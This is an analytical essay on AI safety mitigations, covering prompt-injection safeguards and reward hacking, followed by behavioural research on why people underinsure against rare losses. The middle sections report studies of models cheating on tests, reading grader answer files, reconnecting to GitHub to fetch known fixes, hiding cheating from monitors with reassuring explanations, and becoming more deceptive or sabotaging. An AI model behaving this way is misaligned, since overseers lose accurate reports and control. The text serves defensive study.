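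The last column of the table shows that training a model to resist attacks can make it worse at ordinary tasks. After fine-tuning, Llama-8B completed only about 16 per cent of them, down from 40. He et al. suggest that such a model learns to give up whenever the text it reads looks like a command, so both the attack and the user's task fail. The loss isn't inevitable, since Qwen3-4B completed 65 per cent of ordinary tasks after PIPETTE's training, slightly more than before. Large commercial models may lose less or more than these small ones.

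Filters have a similar drawback. Zorz points out that a detection tool such as PromptGuard discards a suspicious email entirely, so the user also loses any genuine information in it. David C warns buyers against any product whose maker claims it can stop prompt injection, and prefers suppliers who can explain how their products reduce the risk.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

David C has more confidence in safeguards that don't depend on the model's judgement. Ordinary software around the model can block an action regardless of what the model has read. Three such safeguards would suit the assistant in the mailbox example.

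The developer could remove privileges. An assistant that only summarises mail doesn't need to send any, and disabling sending takes only the time to change a setting. The loss of usefulness described earlier arises only if the assistant must also answer mail.

Isolation separates untrusted text from the ability to act. One model reads a stranger's email but has no tools, and may return only an answer in a fixed form, such as a date or an invoice number. A second model has the tools but never sees the email. An instruction planted in the email to forward the bank's messages therefore reaches only the model that cannot forward anything. The attacker can still supply a false invoice number, so isolation protects the choice of action better than it protects the facts. It also rules out requests such as "deal with whatever this email asks", because the right action depends on the email's content.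 David C cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH (2025) as one of the first major publications on preventing injection by design.

With confirmation, the assistant proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. If the assistant sends forty replies a day and an employee takes fifteen seconds to check each one, checking would take only ten minutes a day. But an employee who has approved thousands of harmless replies may stop reading them. The firm could instead require approval only when the assistant writes to a new address or attaches a file. This would take less time and might keep the employee's attention, but it would let through any attack that uses a familiar address and no attachment.

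David C recommends limits of this kind without estimating their cost, so a firm that rejects them as too expensive is relying on its own figures. Some are plainly cheap, such as removing privileges that the product doesn't use, marking untrusted text, asking for approval of rare and dangerous actions, and keeping logs. Logs are useful because attackers usually need several tries, and failed attempts to use a tool can reveal an attack early. Isolation and strict privilege limits make a product less appealing if people want it to act freely on what it reads. Varied attack training is expensive, and only those who train models can do it. Models have no enforced internal boundary, which explains why an attacker can fool an email assistant, but not why an assistant that only needs to summarise email is allowed to send it.

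### Telling a model not to cheat

Since current models generally understand what the user wants, the obvious remedy for reward hacking is to tell them not to cheat. METR tried this in 2025 with OpenAI's o3 on a programming task that the model often cheated on. It ran the task 20 times with each version of the instructions and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero reproduces the results:

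| Addition to the instructions | Share of runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, 70 per cent is two runs fewer than 80 per cent, and 95 per cent is three runs more. These differences are too small to tell whether any of the instructions helped or hurt, but none came close to solving the problem.

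More specific instructions worked better in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), which put models from several developers into eight situations that rewarded cheating. In one, a sales agent could reach its quarterly quota only by recording an invalid sale. When the researchers explicitly prohibited this, cheating fell almost to zero. In another, the agent had to complete a set of written tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. When the researchers told the agent that it could skip a task it couldn't do, the share of runs with a made-up answer fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, which still made one up in 7 per cent.

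The same two remedies worked less well on programming problems with a faulty test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also point out that they knew which form of cheating to prohibit, whereas a deployer could rarely list every form in advance. Prohibitions are easy to add and worth having, but they protect mainly against forms of cheating that someone has already seen.

Instructions are weaker still when training rewards the behaviour they forbid. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models on programming problems with a grading program that the models could trick. Instructions not to trick it delayed the cheating and made it less common, but all four models still learned to cheat. Under these instructions, the models' written reasoning often hid the cheating or presented it as innocent.

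### Hardening the test environment

A developer can also remove opportunities to cheat instead of changing the model. One task in Thaman (2026), *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, required an agent to search a 50-megabyte log for entries that met certain conditions. In one run, o3 listed the files in its workspace, found an index meant for the grading program and copied the answers from it. When Thaman made the index inaccessible, o3 searched the log as the task required.

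Thaman tested 13 models from four developers on multi-step tasks of this kind, first in an environment modelled on common practice and then in a hardened one. The hardened version varied the intermediate results, checked that the agent had done each step, protected the grading program from changes and gave the agent access to fewer files. Cheating fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of runs, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. No single measure accounted for most of the reduction. Used alone, protecting the grading program reduced cheating by about 42 per cent, and limiting file access reduced it by about 37 per cent.

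This is a large benefit with almost no loss of usefulness, and Thaman describes the measures as technically straightforward but rare in public benchmarks. Other evidence supports the claim that they are rare. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, in which the auditors told three leading models to look for ways to cheat. The models found a way to cheat in 22 per cent of the tasks, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used test of agents that work through a computer's command line. These figures measure how many tasks allow cheating, not how often a model cheats without encouragement.

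Hardening a task against reward hacking takes labour, because closing one loophole often leaves others open. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) proposes giving the work to three AI agents. One tries to pass the task's checks without doing the task, another repairs any weakness the first finds, and a third confirms that a legitimate solution still passes. Each repair goes into a shared collection that helps to protect other tasks, so a developer with thousands of tasks need not work out the same repair separately for each one.

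Harder tasks bring some of the cheating back. Thaman made the honest work two to ten times more demanding without adding new ways to cheat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had not cheated on the standard tasks, cheated in 1.8 and 1.2 per cent of runs, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable individually, but none of the 13 models cheated less. A model's good record on one set of tasks may also be a poor guide to its behaviour on another. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

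Developers face the same difficulty during training. Alibaba's Qwen Team trained coding agents on real software bugs whose fixes were already public. According to the team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), it first removed the links and later code changes that would have revealed the fixes. As training went on, the agents learned to reconnect their copies to GitHub, where the originals were hosted, or to download the history by other means. The agents needed internet access to install software and read documentation, so instead of cutting it off, the team blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a tool for fetching data from the network, and told the agent why. The team then read samples of the agents' work and judged that the cheating had effectively stopped.

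The block was a simple text rule, so it took little computing power to run. But it only worked against routes the team had already noticed agents using. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler routes, unless developers also keep improving the tests.

### Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, so a developer can also add a monitor that reads each attempt and lowers the score when it finds cheating. Training should then favour honest work.

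In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team reported trying this with another model, Qwen-Turbo. The team had already hardened the training environment, and most kinds of suspicious behaviour were no longer associated with a higher chance of passing the tests, but looking up a finished solution still was. It occurred in only 4 per cent of attempts, but 72 per cent of those passed, compared with 60 per cent of all attempts. The team therefore built a monitor that checked the record of each attempt, including its commands, network connections and edited files, and penalised the parts that matched known forms of cheating. An AI reviewer periodically examined recent attempts for new forms, which the team added to the monitor's list.

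The team compared training with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Average result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without detected cheating | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with detected cheating | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Honest success rose by 20 percentage points, but the total pass rate, which is the sum of the other two rows, fell by nearly 8. A developer that looked only at the total would conclude that the monitor had made the model worse. It could reject an effective mitigation without any bias about risk, because it counts cheating as success when it measures progress. If customers and investors compare models by the same total, the developer could even be right to expect a commercial loss from using the monitor.

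The main weakness of this result is that the team used the monitor to judge the monitor's own success. A model that had learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed would also have scored 0.6 per cent. METR warned in 2025 that penalties encourage cheating that is harder to detect.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built programming tasks with a known loophole, so they could count the cheating directly. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B ten times with each kind of monitor. With simple penalties, most of the runs still ended in cheating. Monitors that had been accurate before training became less accurate because the model learned to cheat in ways they did not detect. For example, when the monitor was a larger language model that read the code, the small model began to surround its cheating with reassuring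 explanations. The share of cheating attempts with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5 to 29 per cent.

Monitor errors did much less harm when they were random. Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that was right only 70 per cent of the time but made its mistakes at random. It worked at least as well as the realistic monitors, even though some of those had started out more accurate. Because the random mistakes followed no pattern, the model could not learn to exploit them. With a simulated accuracy of 90 per cent, cheating earned an average reward of about 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Real monitors make systematic mistakes, and a model that finds one can cheat without being penalised.

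Better-designed monitors helped in two other settings, where the model could flatter patients or invent facts for biographies. In some cases they brought the behaviour back down to its level before training. The Qwen Team may have done better than the simple penalties because it kept updating its monitor and checked what the agent had done as well as the finished code. This is a guess, since the two studies used different models and tasks, but it suggests that effective monitoring takes continuing work, unlike a rule that a developer can write once.

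METR suggested that when a monitor detects cheating, the developer should repair the test instead of punishing the model. This puts less pressure on the model to learn concealment, but someone has to make the repairs. Developers can also have a second agent review the finished code. Hu and colleagues found that this reduced how much cheating got through, though separate reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

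### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach and gives the model permission to cheat during training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe it as a way to train on imperfect tests when better ones would be too expensive. It has three steps:

1. The developer adds a line to the training instructions that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, for example code that works only on the tests provided.
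2. The model cheats and training rewards it, but the cheating now counts as following an instruction.
3. The developer removes the line before releasing the model, which should no longer cheat because nobody is asking it to.

In four settings, Wichers and colleagues found that models learned less of the unwanted behaviour while losing little of the ability the training was meant to teach. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated in nearly every attempt when the instructions described the loophole, and almost never after the researchers removed that description.

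Other tests were less successful. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) compares inoculation prompting with a competing method on programming tasks. After inoculation, models still cheated in 23 to 45 per cent of attempts, depending on their instructions during the test. Results also varied widely between training runs.

Developers have another reason to use inoculation. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Rogero reports that further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation worked better, probably because a model learns a general disregard for what people want when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it has permission. Rogero notes that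 researchers still understand the effect poorly.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that honest solutions could not earn the reward. Without inoculation, the models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, such as one in which an AI trading assistant could frame a human colleague. With inoculation, models still learned to cheat, but they scored about the same in these scenarios as models that had never learned to cheat.

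The evidence on side effects is mixed too. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), that found no measurable benefit from inoculation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide the wider misbehaviour until something in the model's instructions or situation triggers it. A developer who tested an inoculated model only in ordinary conditions might then release it in the mistaken belief that it is safe.

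A developer also cannot easily inoculate a model against training that someone else will do later. Jose and Stastny tried this by first training Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, but after learning to cheat, it behaved worse in the unrelated scenarios than models that had never seen the documents. This matters when a company buys a model and trains it further, because the original developer no longer controls the instructions.

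### Which reward-hacking measures a developer can afford

Inoculation prompting is among the easiest measures to try because it needs only a line in the training instructions, though the developer must still test whether it worked. Specific prohibitions and permission to skip an impossible task are just as easy to add, and deployers can use them without access to the model's training. Closing known routes to reward hacking in a test environment takes more work, but Thaman's results suggest that it need not make the model less useful. A developer that leaves an answer file where an agent can read it therefore cannot claim that no mitigation exists.

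The measures that take substantial resources are those that need constant attention: finding new forms of cheating, updating monitors as the model adapts, and having people or other models review finished work. These measures may also lower the scores the public uses to judge a model, even when the model gets better at doing tasks without cheating.

No method yet reliably removes a model's tendency to cheat when tasks become harder or it finds a new opportunity. Developers also can't reliably tell a model that has stopped cheating from one that has learned to cheat unnoticed, except in experiments like Wong and colleagues', where the researchers know the loophole in advance. These gaps could explain why even a careful developer releases a model that sometimes cheats in unfamiliar ways, but they don't explain why an exploit that researchers described years ago would still work.

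## Controlled experiments with individuals, managers and groups

A firm can have good reasons to leave an old exploit unfixed, but an experimenter can remove most of them by setting the price of protection, guaranteeing that it works, and making the person who decides bear the whole loss. If people still buy too little protection, they have probably made a mistake. Most of these experiments use small stakes and imaginary storms, floods or gambles.

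### Paying to avoid an unlikely loss

In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), McClelland, Schulze and Coursey had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss. The chance of the loss ranged from 1 to 90 per cent. On average, people bid close to the expected loss except when the chance was 1 per cent. The expected loss was then 4 cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid far more.

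McClelland and colleagues then raised the loss to $40 and kept the chance at 1 per cent. The split appeared again and lasted through 50 rounds. The people who bid nothing may have learned very little from experience, because if each round was a separate draw, someone playing all 50 had about a 60 per cent chance of never seeing the loss.

High stakes may not be enough to make people protect themselves against unlikely losses. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment with large stakes and very small chances of loss, in which many people refused to pay anything for protection and many others offered surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the odds vague, fewer people refused and the rest offered more. Deployers can't know the exact chance of a successful prompt injection, but this experiment suggests that vague odds alone are a poor explanation for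 neglecting the risk.

The size and frequency of a loss also affect whether people protect themselves against it. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, even though insurance is mainly meant for the latter. One explanation the paper considers is that people refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below some threshold. Kunreuther and colleagues later applied this idea to the family who ignored their flood risk. Theil notes in *To Insure or not to Insure* that later studies found a somewhat weaker effect. If AI firms behave the same way, they will put more effort into preventing the weekly annoyances of reward hacking than into preventing a rare but ruinous theft through an email assistant.

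### Learning about a rare event from experience

The insurance experiments mostly gave people the odds. Outside the laboratory, people often must judge a risk from what has happened to them so far. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared the two situations with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read the odds. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random from the option behind that button. They could press as often as they liked before choosing an option to play for real, at 2 cents a point. Each student faced three of the six choices below.

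| First option | Second option | Chose first option after reading the odds | Chose first option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
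| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The average gap between the groups was 36 percentage points. In every row, the students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than its probability warranted, although the gap in the second row could be due to chance.

The choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32 is the closest to a decision about protection. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss is slightly better. Most students who had read the odds took the certain loss, and most who had sampled the outcomes gambled. Of the 25 samplers, 12 had seen the large loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 gambled, compared with 6 of the other 13.

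Students typically pressed each button about seven times, which is too few to learn much about an event with a 10 per cent chance. They also gave more weight to their later draws. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75 per cent of final choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half. Since rare events are seldom recent, this habit would lead people to neglect them even after a long search.

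Psychologists disagree about how much of the gap comes from sampling error. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Fox and Hadar's argument that small samples account for it, but argue that people underweight rare events beyond this. If small samples are the whole problem, a longer record of incidents should fix it, but people who underweight what they have seen need some other help. Telling them the odds over several years may help, though Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, leave open whether the effect lasts.

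The firm in the earlier example will probably go five years without a successful attack, and its managers could easily conclude that nobody is attacking assistants like theirs. A developer that runs thousands of simulated attacks on its own model sees successful attacks often. Experience is therefore more likely to mislead a small deployer than a leading developer, at least about failures the developer tests for.

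### Preparing for one hurricane after another

Decisions about protection usually recur, so people have chances to correct their mistakes. Meyer (2012), in *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes*, begins with a simple model of how they might learn. Each year a homeowner decides whether to put up storm shutters. The probability of doing so in year t is:

P(t) = αP(t − 1) + (1 − α)x(t − 1)

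Here α measures how strongly the homeowner sticks to old habits, and x measures how much the previous year encouraged the use of shutters. x is 1 after a year with a storm, but after a quiet year it is only as large as the homeowner's sense of what a storm could have done.

In one of Meyer's examples, α is 0.6, storms come in one year out of five, and x is 0.2 after a quiet year. The homeowner then puts up shutters in about 36 per cent of years, although in the model they are worth their cost every year. A storm raises the probability from this average to 62 per cent, and three quiet years then lower it to 45, 35 and 29 per cent. If imagined losses influenced the homeowner as much as real ones, x would always be 1 and the homeowner would eventually put up shutters every year.

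Meyer built a computer game to find out how real people learn, and recruited 203 students and staff at a university in the north-eastern United States to play it. For three hurricane seasons, each player owned a house worth 50,000 imaginary dollars. Whenever a storm approached, the player could buy up to half protection for $500 or full protection for $2,500, which lasted only for that storm. Players could spend as much as they wanted. Full protection was the best choice for 86 per cent of the storms that could do damage.

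Players were fairly good at recognising the storms that threatened them, but when a storm called for full protection, they bought 44 per cent too little on average. They bought full protection on 33 per cent of these occasions in the first season and 50 per cent in the third. By then, their combined spending and losses were still 186 per cent higher than under the best policy.

Players bought more protection the more damage they had suffered in the previous two storms, even after Meyer controlled for the strength and closeness of the new storm and for differences between players. After each storm, the game also showed players what they would have lost without protection, but this had no detectable effect on what they bought next. Players tended to buy less after a storm that did no damage, whether the storm had missed the house or their protection had prevented the damage.

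In another version of the game, 130 new players could buy half of the available protection permanently but had to renew the other half each season. They did better, reaching just over 80 per cent of full protection by their third house, but they were slow to renew the seasonal half. Permanent measures helped because they stayed in place after players stopped worrying about storms. A fixed limit on what an email assistant can do has the same advantage over a monthly review, which someone can cancel after a few months without problems.

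Players in the games had no budget limit, no other use for the money and nobody else to bear the damage, which rules out several of the good reasons for declining protection. Meyer suggests that they may also have given too much weight to a cost that was certain and immediate, even when the storm was only seconds away. A weakness of the games is that the rewards were small, so some players may not have tried very hard to find the best policy. Players received $10 for taking part, and Meyer paid a bonus of up to $50 to only two or three of them, chosen at random.

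### When a near miss makes people less careful

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes a firm's AI assistant send the firm's customer list to an attacker, and the message bounces only because the attacker mistyped the address. The firm has learned, without being harmed, that an attack can get past all its controls, and it should become more careful.

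In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Different participants read that the manager's decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Both students and NASA staff rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure. They judged the manager largely by an outcome that luck had decided. An organisation that judges managers this way has little reason to investigate near misses.

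In a further experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed all participants the same failure data but gave only some of them an extra paragraph about near misses. Those who read about the near misses chose a riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. The researchers suggest that people form a feeling of risk by association and a numerical estimate by following rules, so one can change without the other. A company's risk register could therefore show the same number before and after a near miss even though the people who use it now worry less.

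Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied decisions about a home in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. According to Newswise, both members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters bought less flood insurance, or none, if they had experienced a near miss with flooding. People who had escaped a hurricane by chance were also less willing to evacuate from the next one. Participants responded this way even though they had information suggesting that the risk was high.

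Feeling safer after a quiet period can be rational. Suppose a deployer thinks its yearly chance of a successful attack is equally likely to be 10 or 40 per cent, an average of 25 per cent. After three years without a successful attack, the lower figure is more plausible, and the deployer should reduce its estimate to about 17 per cent. But the bounced message is different evidence, because the attack worked until the last step. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants were updating their estimates in this way, and concluded that a change in felt risk better explained the riskier choices.

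### When a near miss makes people more careful

After the same close call, one manager may report that the firm lost no data, while another reports that only a typing error saved the customer list. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested the effect of this difference in three settings: evacuating from a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risk afterwards. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged people to protect themselves. The pattern held across levels of real expertise.

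In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes resilient near misses from vulnerable ones. A near miss seems resilient when people notice only that everything survived, and vulnerable when some detail draws attention to the harm that could have followed. Dillon believes that this detail changes how bad the consequences seem more than how likely they seem. If so, an incident report should include which controls failed and what the attacker would have obtained, because "attack unsuccessful" alone omits the information most likely to change anyone's behaviour.

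Motives also affect how people interpret a near loss. *Take a risk or proceed with caution* (2020) presents three studies as evidence that not everyone takes false comfort from one. People who were strongly focused on preventing losses saw more danger in a near loss. A security team may therefore react to a bounced message with alarm, while a sales team sees it as proof that the product is safe.

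The size of the near-miss effect is less certain than its existence. In a partial replication, players of Meyer's hurricane game bought slightly less protection after a storm of the highest category had passed them at a distance, but the effect appeared limited to these extreme storms. One experiment in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* found instead that a near miss made people choose the safer response more often when the researchers described the outcomes as gains. Participants may have taken a near miss in computer security as a sign of weakness, which would fit Tinsley and colleagues' account. The result suggests that a blocked prompt injection may not make a firm complacent.

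### When groups decide

Companies usually make important decisions in groups, which might catch mistakes that a person alone would miss. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer reviewed comparisons of individuals and groups in *Bias in Judgment* (1996) and found no general pattern in which were more biased. They used a model to show that the result depends on how common the error is among members and how the group reaches its decision.

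A calculation shows why. Suppose five managers each judge a risk independently and the majority decides. If each has a 30 per cent chance of dismissing a serious risk, the committee has a 16 per cent chance of dismissing it, but if each has a 70 per cent chance, the committee's chance rises to 84 per cent. Voting therefore makes an error more likely when each manager is more likely than not to make it. If instead one manager who sees the problem can always convince the others, the committee dismisses the risk only when all five managers miss it, which happens 17 per cent of the time at the same 70 per cent rate. A written test result that anyone can check might help that manager convince the others.

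Charness and Sutter (2012) are more optimistic about groups' reasoning in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*. They describe an experiment in which more than half of people working alone made a well-known probability error, compared with about a quarter of those working in groups of three. But they also find that groups tend to pursue their own interests more strongly than individuals. A product committee might correct one member's optimism about attacks on the firm and still give less weight to customers than that member would have alone.

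Gong, Baron and Kunreuther (2009), in *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, compared individuals and groups in a prisoner's dilemma. Groups cooperated less than individuals when the payoffs were certain, as earlier research had found, but more when failing to cooperate only created a chance of loss. The researchers propose that group members wanted to avoid guilt and blame for harming others, and felt pressure to follow social norms. This is encouraging for AI, where a missing control usually puts others at risk rather than causing a certain loss. But the effect may be weaker if the people at risk are strangers to the group, since they can't easily blame it.

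In *Bayesian Analysis of Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2009), Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues had people play repeated games in which each player's risk depended partly on the other's choices. Players cooperated much less when losses depended on chance than when they were certain. They responded to whether they had just suffered a loss as well as to what their partner had done, so a chance loss could disrupt cooperation even when neither player had changed strategy.

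These games don't show what happens when each firm would buy a control if it could trust the others to do so. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested a similar problem, without random losses, in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Players chose a level of effort, and the lowest choice limited everyone's reward. Most pairs who kept the same partner learned to reach the best outcome, but groups of fourteen to sixteen fell to the worst. Two companies whose assistants exchange documents might therefore settle on good controls by themselves, while a large network would probably need an outside rule or assurance.

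Near misses may also affect behavior partly through people's expectations about others. In *Near-losses in insurance markets* (2019), near losses changed the supply of and demand for insurance when participants were uncertain how others would act, but they did not change what individuals thought the insurance was worth. Dillon raises a question that remains open: if some members of a group have had a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one, which experience will dominate when the group discusses them?

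### Specialists, budgets and legal duties

There seems to be no published experiment in which AI developers decide whether to pay for a mitigation, so the closest evidence comes from computer security. In *Decision-making and biases in cybersecurity capability development*, Jalali and colleagues (2018) had 67 people manage a simulated business and decide how much to invest in security when attacks were unpredictable and new defences took time to build. Across 1,479 runs, experienced security professionals and people without experience made similar systematic errors. The professionals understood the delays no better, and did worse when there was less uncertainty. Together with the results for NASA staff and disaster experts, this makes it unlikely that hiring specialists is enough to prevent such mistakes.

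These experiments left out much that firms give specialists, such as test results, colleagues who challenge them, and weeks to prepare a recommendation. Specialists also have to work within a budget. Meyer's players never had to choose between storm protection and another useful purchase, but a security team may have to leave a known weakness open to repair a worse one. An experimenter who saw only the open weakness would record underprotection, even though the team had set its priorities correctly.

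Legal duties could make managers either more or less likely to examine a risk. A manager who must sign a document accepting a risk may examine that risk more closely than a student playing for a small bonus, but fear of liability may also keep the manager from asking for a test. None of the insurance or hurricane experiments gave participants a reason to prefer ignorance, and most gave them no way to pass the loss on to someone else. The experiments can show that people neglect hazards even without such incentives, but they can't be used to estimate what share of a real firm's neglect comes from bias.

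A one-hour task can also hardly reproduce the influence of leadership. Madsen and colleagues studied a database of problems during NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. Design World reports that the agency was more likely to recognise near misses, instead of passing them off as successes, when its leaders emphasised safety and the significance of the projects. Madsen thinks leaders have to back up such statements, because employees quickly notice what managers really value. The effect of the leaders' emphasis can't be separated from everything else that changed at NASA over two decades, but the records suggest that an organisation can learn to recognise its own near misses.

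In computer security, people have to notice a close call before they can interpret it. Van Steen and colleagues (2026) point out that an attack can get past some defences before another defence or an attentive employee stops it. For an AI assistant, the evidence might be a single refused request to send a file among thousands of ordinary log entries.

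## Records of how households and companies respond to disasters

Records of real disasters cover decisions people made about their own homes, jobs and money, with stakes that small experiments cannot match. But researchers using these records cannot control the price of protection or stop people from moving house. To find evidence of bias, they need an event that changed how a danger felt without changing the danger itself, and they must check whether something other than bias could explain the behaviour.

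### Flood insurance after a flood

American home insurance excludes flood damage, so homeowners who want flood coverage must buy a separate policy each year through the federal National Flood Insurance Program. The government sets prices by flood zone and doesn't raise them for a house that has just flooded. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) could therefore treat a change in sales after a flood as a sign that homeowners had changed their minds about the risk.

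Gallagher measured flood insurance take-up, in policies per person, in communities across 2,704 counties from 1990 to 2007. The study compares each flooded community's take-up with its level the year before the flood, after adjusting for statewide changes each year. This isolates the effect of the flood if, given a community's geography, the year a flood comes is random. Take-up showed no trend in the years before a flood, which is consistent with that assumption. It rose by 8 per cent in the year of the flood and peaked the year after at 9 per cent above its pre-flood level. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could detect no difference from that level.

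A rise after a flood can be rational, because a flood is evidence about the risk. Gallagher considers homeowners who estimate their yearly chance of a flood as:

(S + α) / (t + α + β)

Here S is the number of floods in t years of records, and α and β describe the homeowners' beliefs before they saw any records. Suppose α is 1 and β is 9, and two towns have each had five floods in 50 years. Residents of both estimate the yearly chance of a flood at 6/60, or 10 per cent. The next year only one town floods, so its residents raise their estimate to 7/61 (11.5 per cent) while the others lower theirs to 6/61 (9.8 per cent). After nine more years without a flood in either town, the estimates are 7/70 and 6/70. Both have fallen, but the flooded town's is still a sixth higher than the other's, as it was in the year of the flood.

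The insurance records do not show this difference. When Gallagher simulated homeowners who used the full history of floods, the simulation predicted too small a jump in insurance coverage and too slow a decline. It fitted the records better when old floods counted for less than recent ones. For example, if a flood lost a fifth of its influence every year, it would have only 13 per cent left after nine years.

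News coverage mattered too. In communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, take-up rose by about 3 per cent, a third as much as in the flooded communities. Distance from the flood made little difference once Gallagher accounted for television markets. Homeowners responded no more strongly when the flooded county had a flood history like their own, and people in flooded areas responded about equally to expensive and cheap floods. This looks like simplification, because homeowners seem to have noticed the flood without considering what it meant for their own house. A deployer could make the same mistake by tightening security on its email assistant after a famous attack on a different product, while ignoring an obscure report about the assistant it uses.

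Take-up may have declined because people moved house, rather than because residents forgot the flood. Newcomers may not know about an old flood or think it worth the effort to find out. Gallagher showed that a model could reproduce the pattern if 5.5 per cent of residents were new each year and knew only of floods since their arrival. Take-up fell quickly in growing communities and hardly at all in shrinking ones, as this explanation predicts. But counties with many newcomers responded much like counties with few.

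Dropping the insurance isn't clearly a mistake either, since most homeowners paid 30 to 40 per cent more than the expected damage. Someone who could afford to repair the house might reasonably go without it. Gallagher's results are therefore better evidence about how people form beliefs than about whether they buy too little cover. Cover is certainly low, though. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2024) cites estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties have no flood insurance.

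### How soon households drop their cover

Gallagher had only yearly totals for each community, so couldn't see who cancelled. Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, followed individual policies by identification number. Of the 841,000 policies that began in 2001, 73 per cent were still in force after one year, 49 per cent after two and 20 per cent after eight. For policies that began between 2001 and 2006, the median life was two to four years.

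These figures don't isolate a cause, so Michel-Kerjan and colleagues used census surveys to judge how much moving could explain. In an average year, 15.6 per cent of respondents had lived somewhere else a year before. If policyholders moved at that rate and nobody else cancelled, about 84 per cent of policies would remain in force after one year and 71 per cent after two. Many people must therefore have dropped their cover without moving.

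Forgetting is only one possible reason people drop flood insurance. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues note that a family short of money may have to choose between flood insurance and car or health insurance. People who made a small claim in their first year kept their policies longer than people who made none, as a theory of fading memory would suggest, but people who made a very large claim dropped theirs sooner. Some may have left a ruined house, and others may have wrongly reasoned that a place that has just flooded won't flood again for years.

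Living in a zone the government classed as high-risk made almost no difference to how long people kept an insurance policy, even though many mortgage holders there were legally required to have one. Perhaps people pay little attention to official probabilities, or perhaps lenders checked for insurance only when they made the loan.

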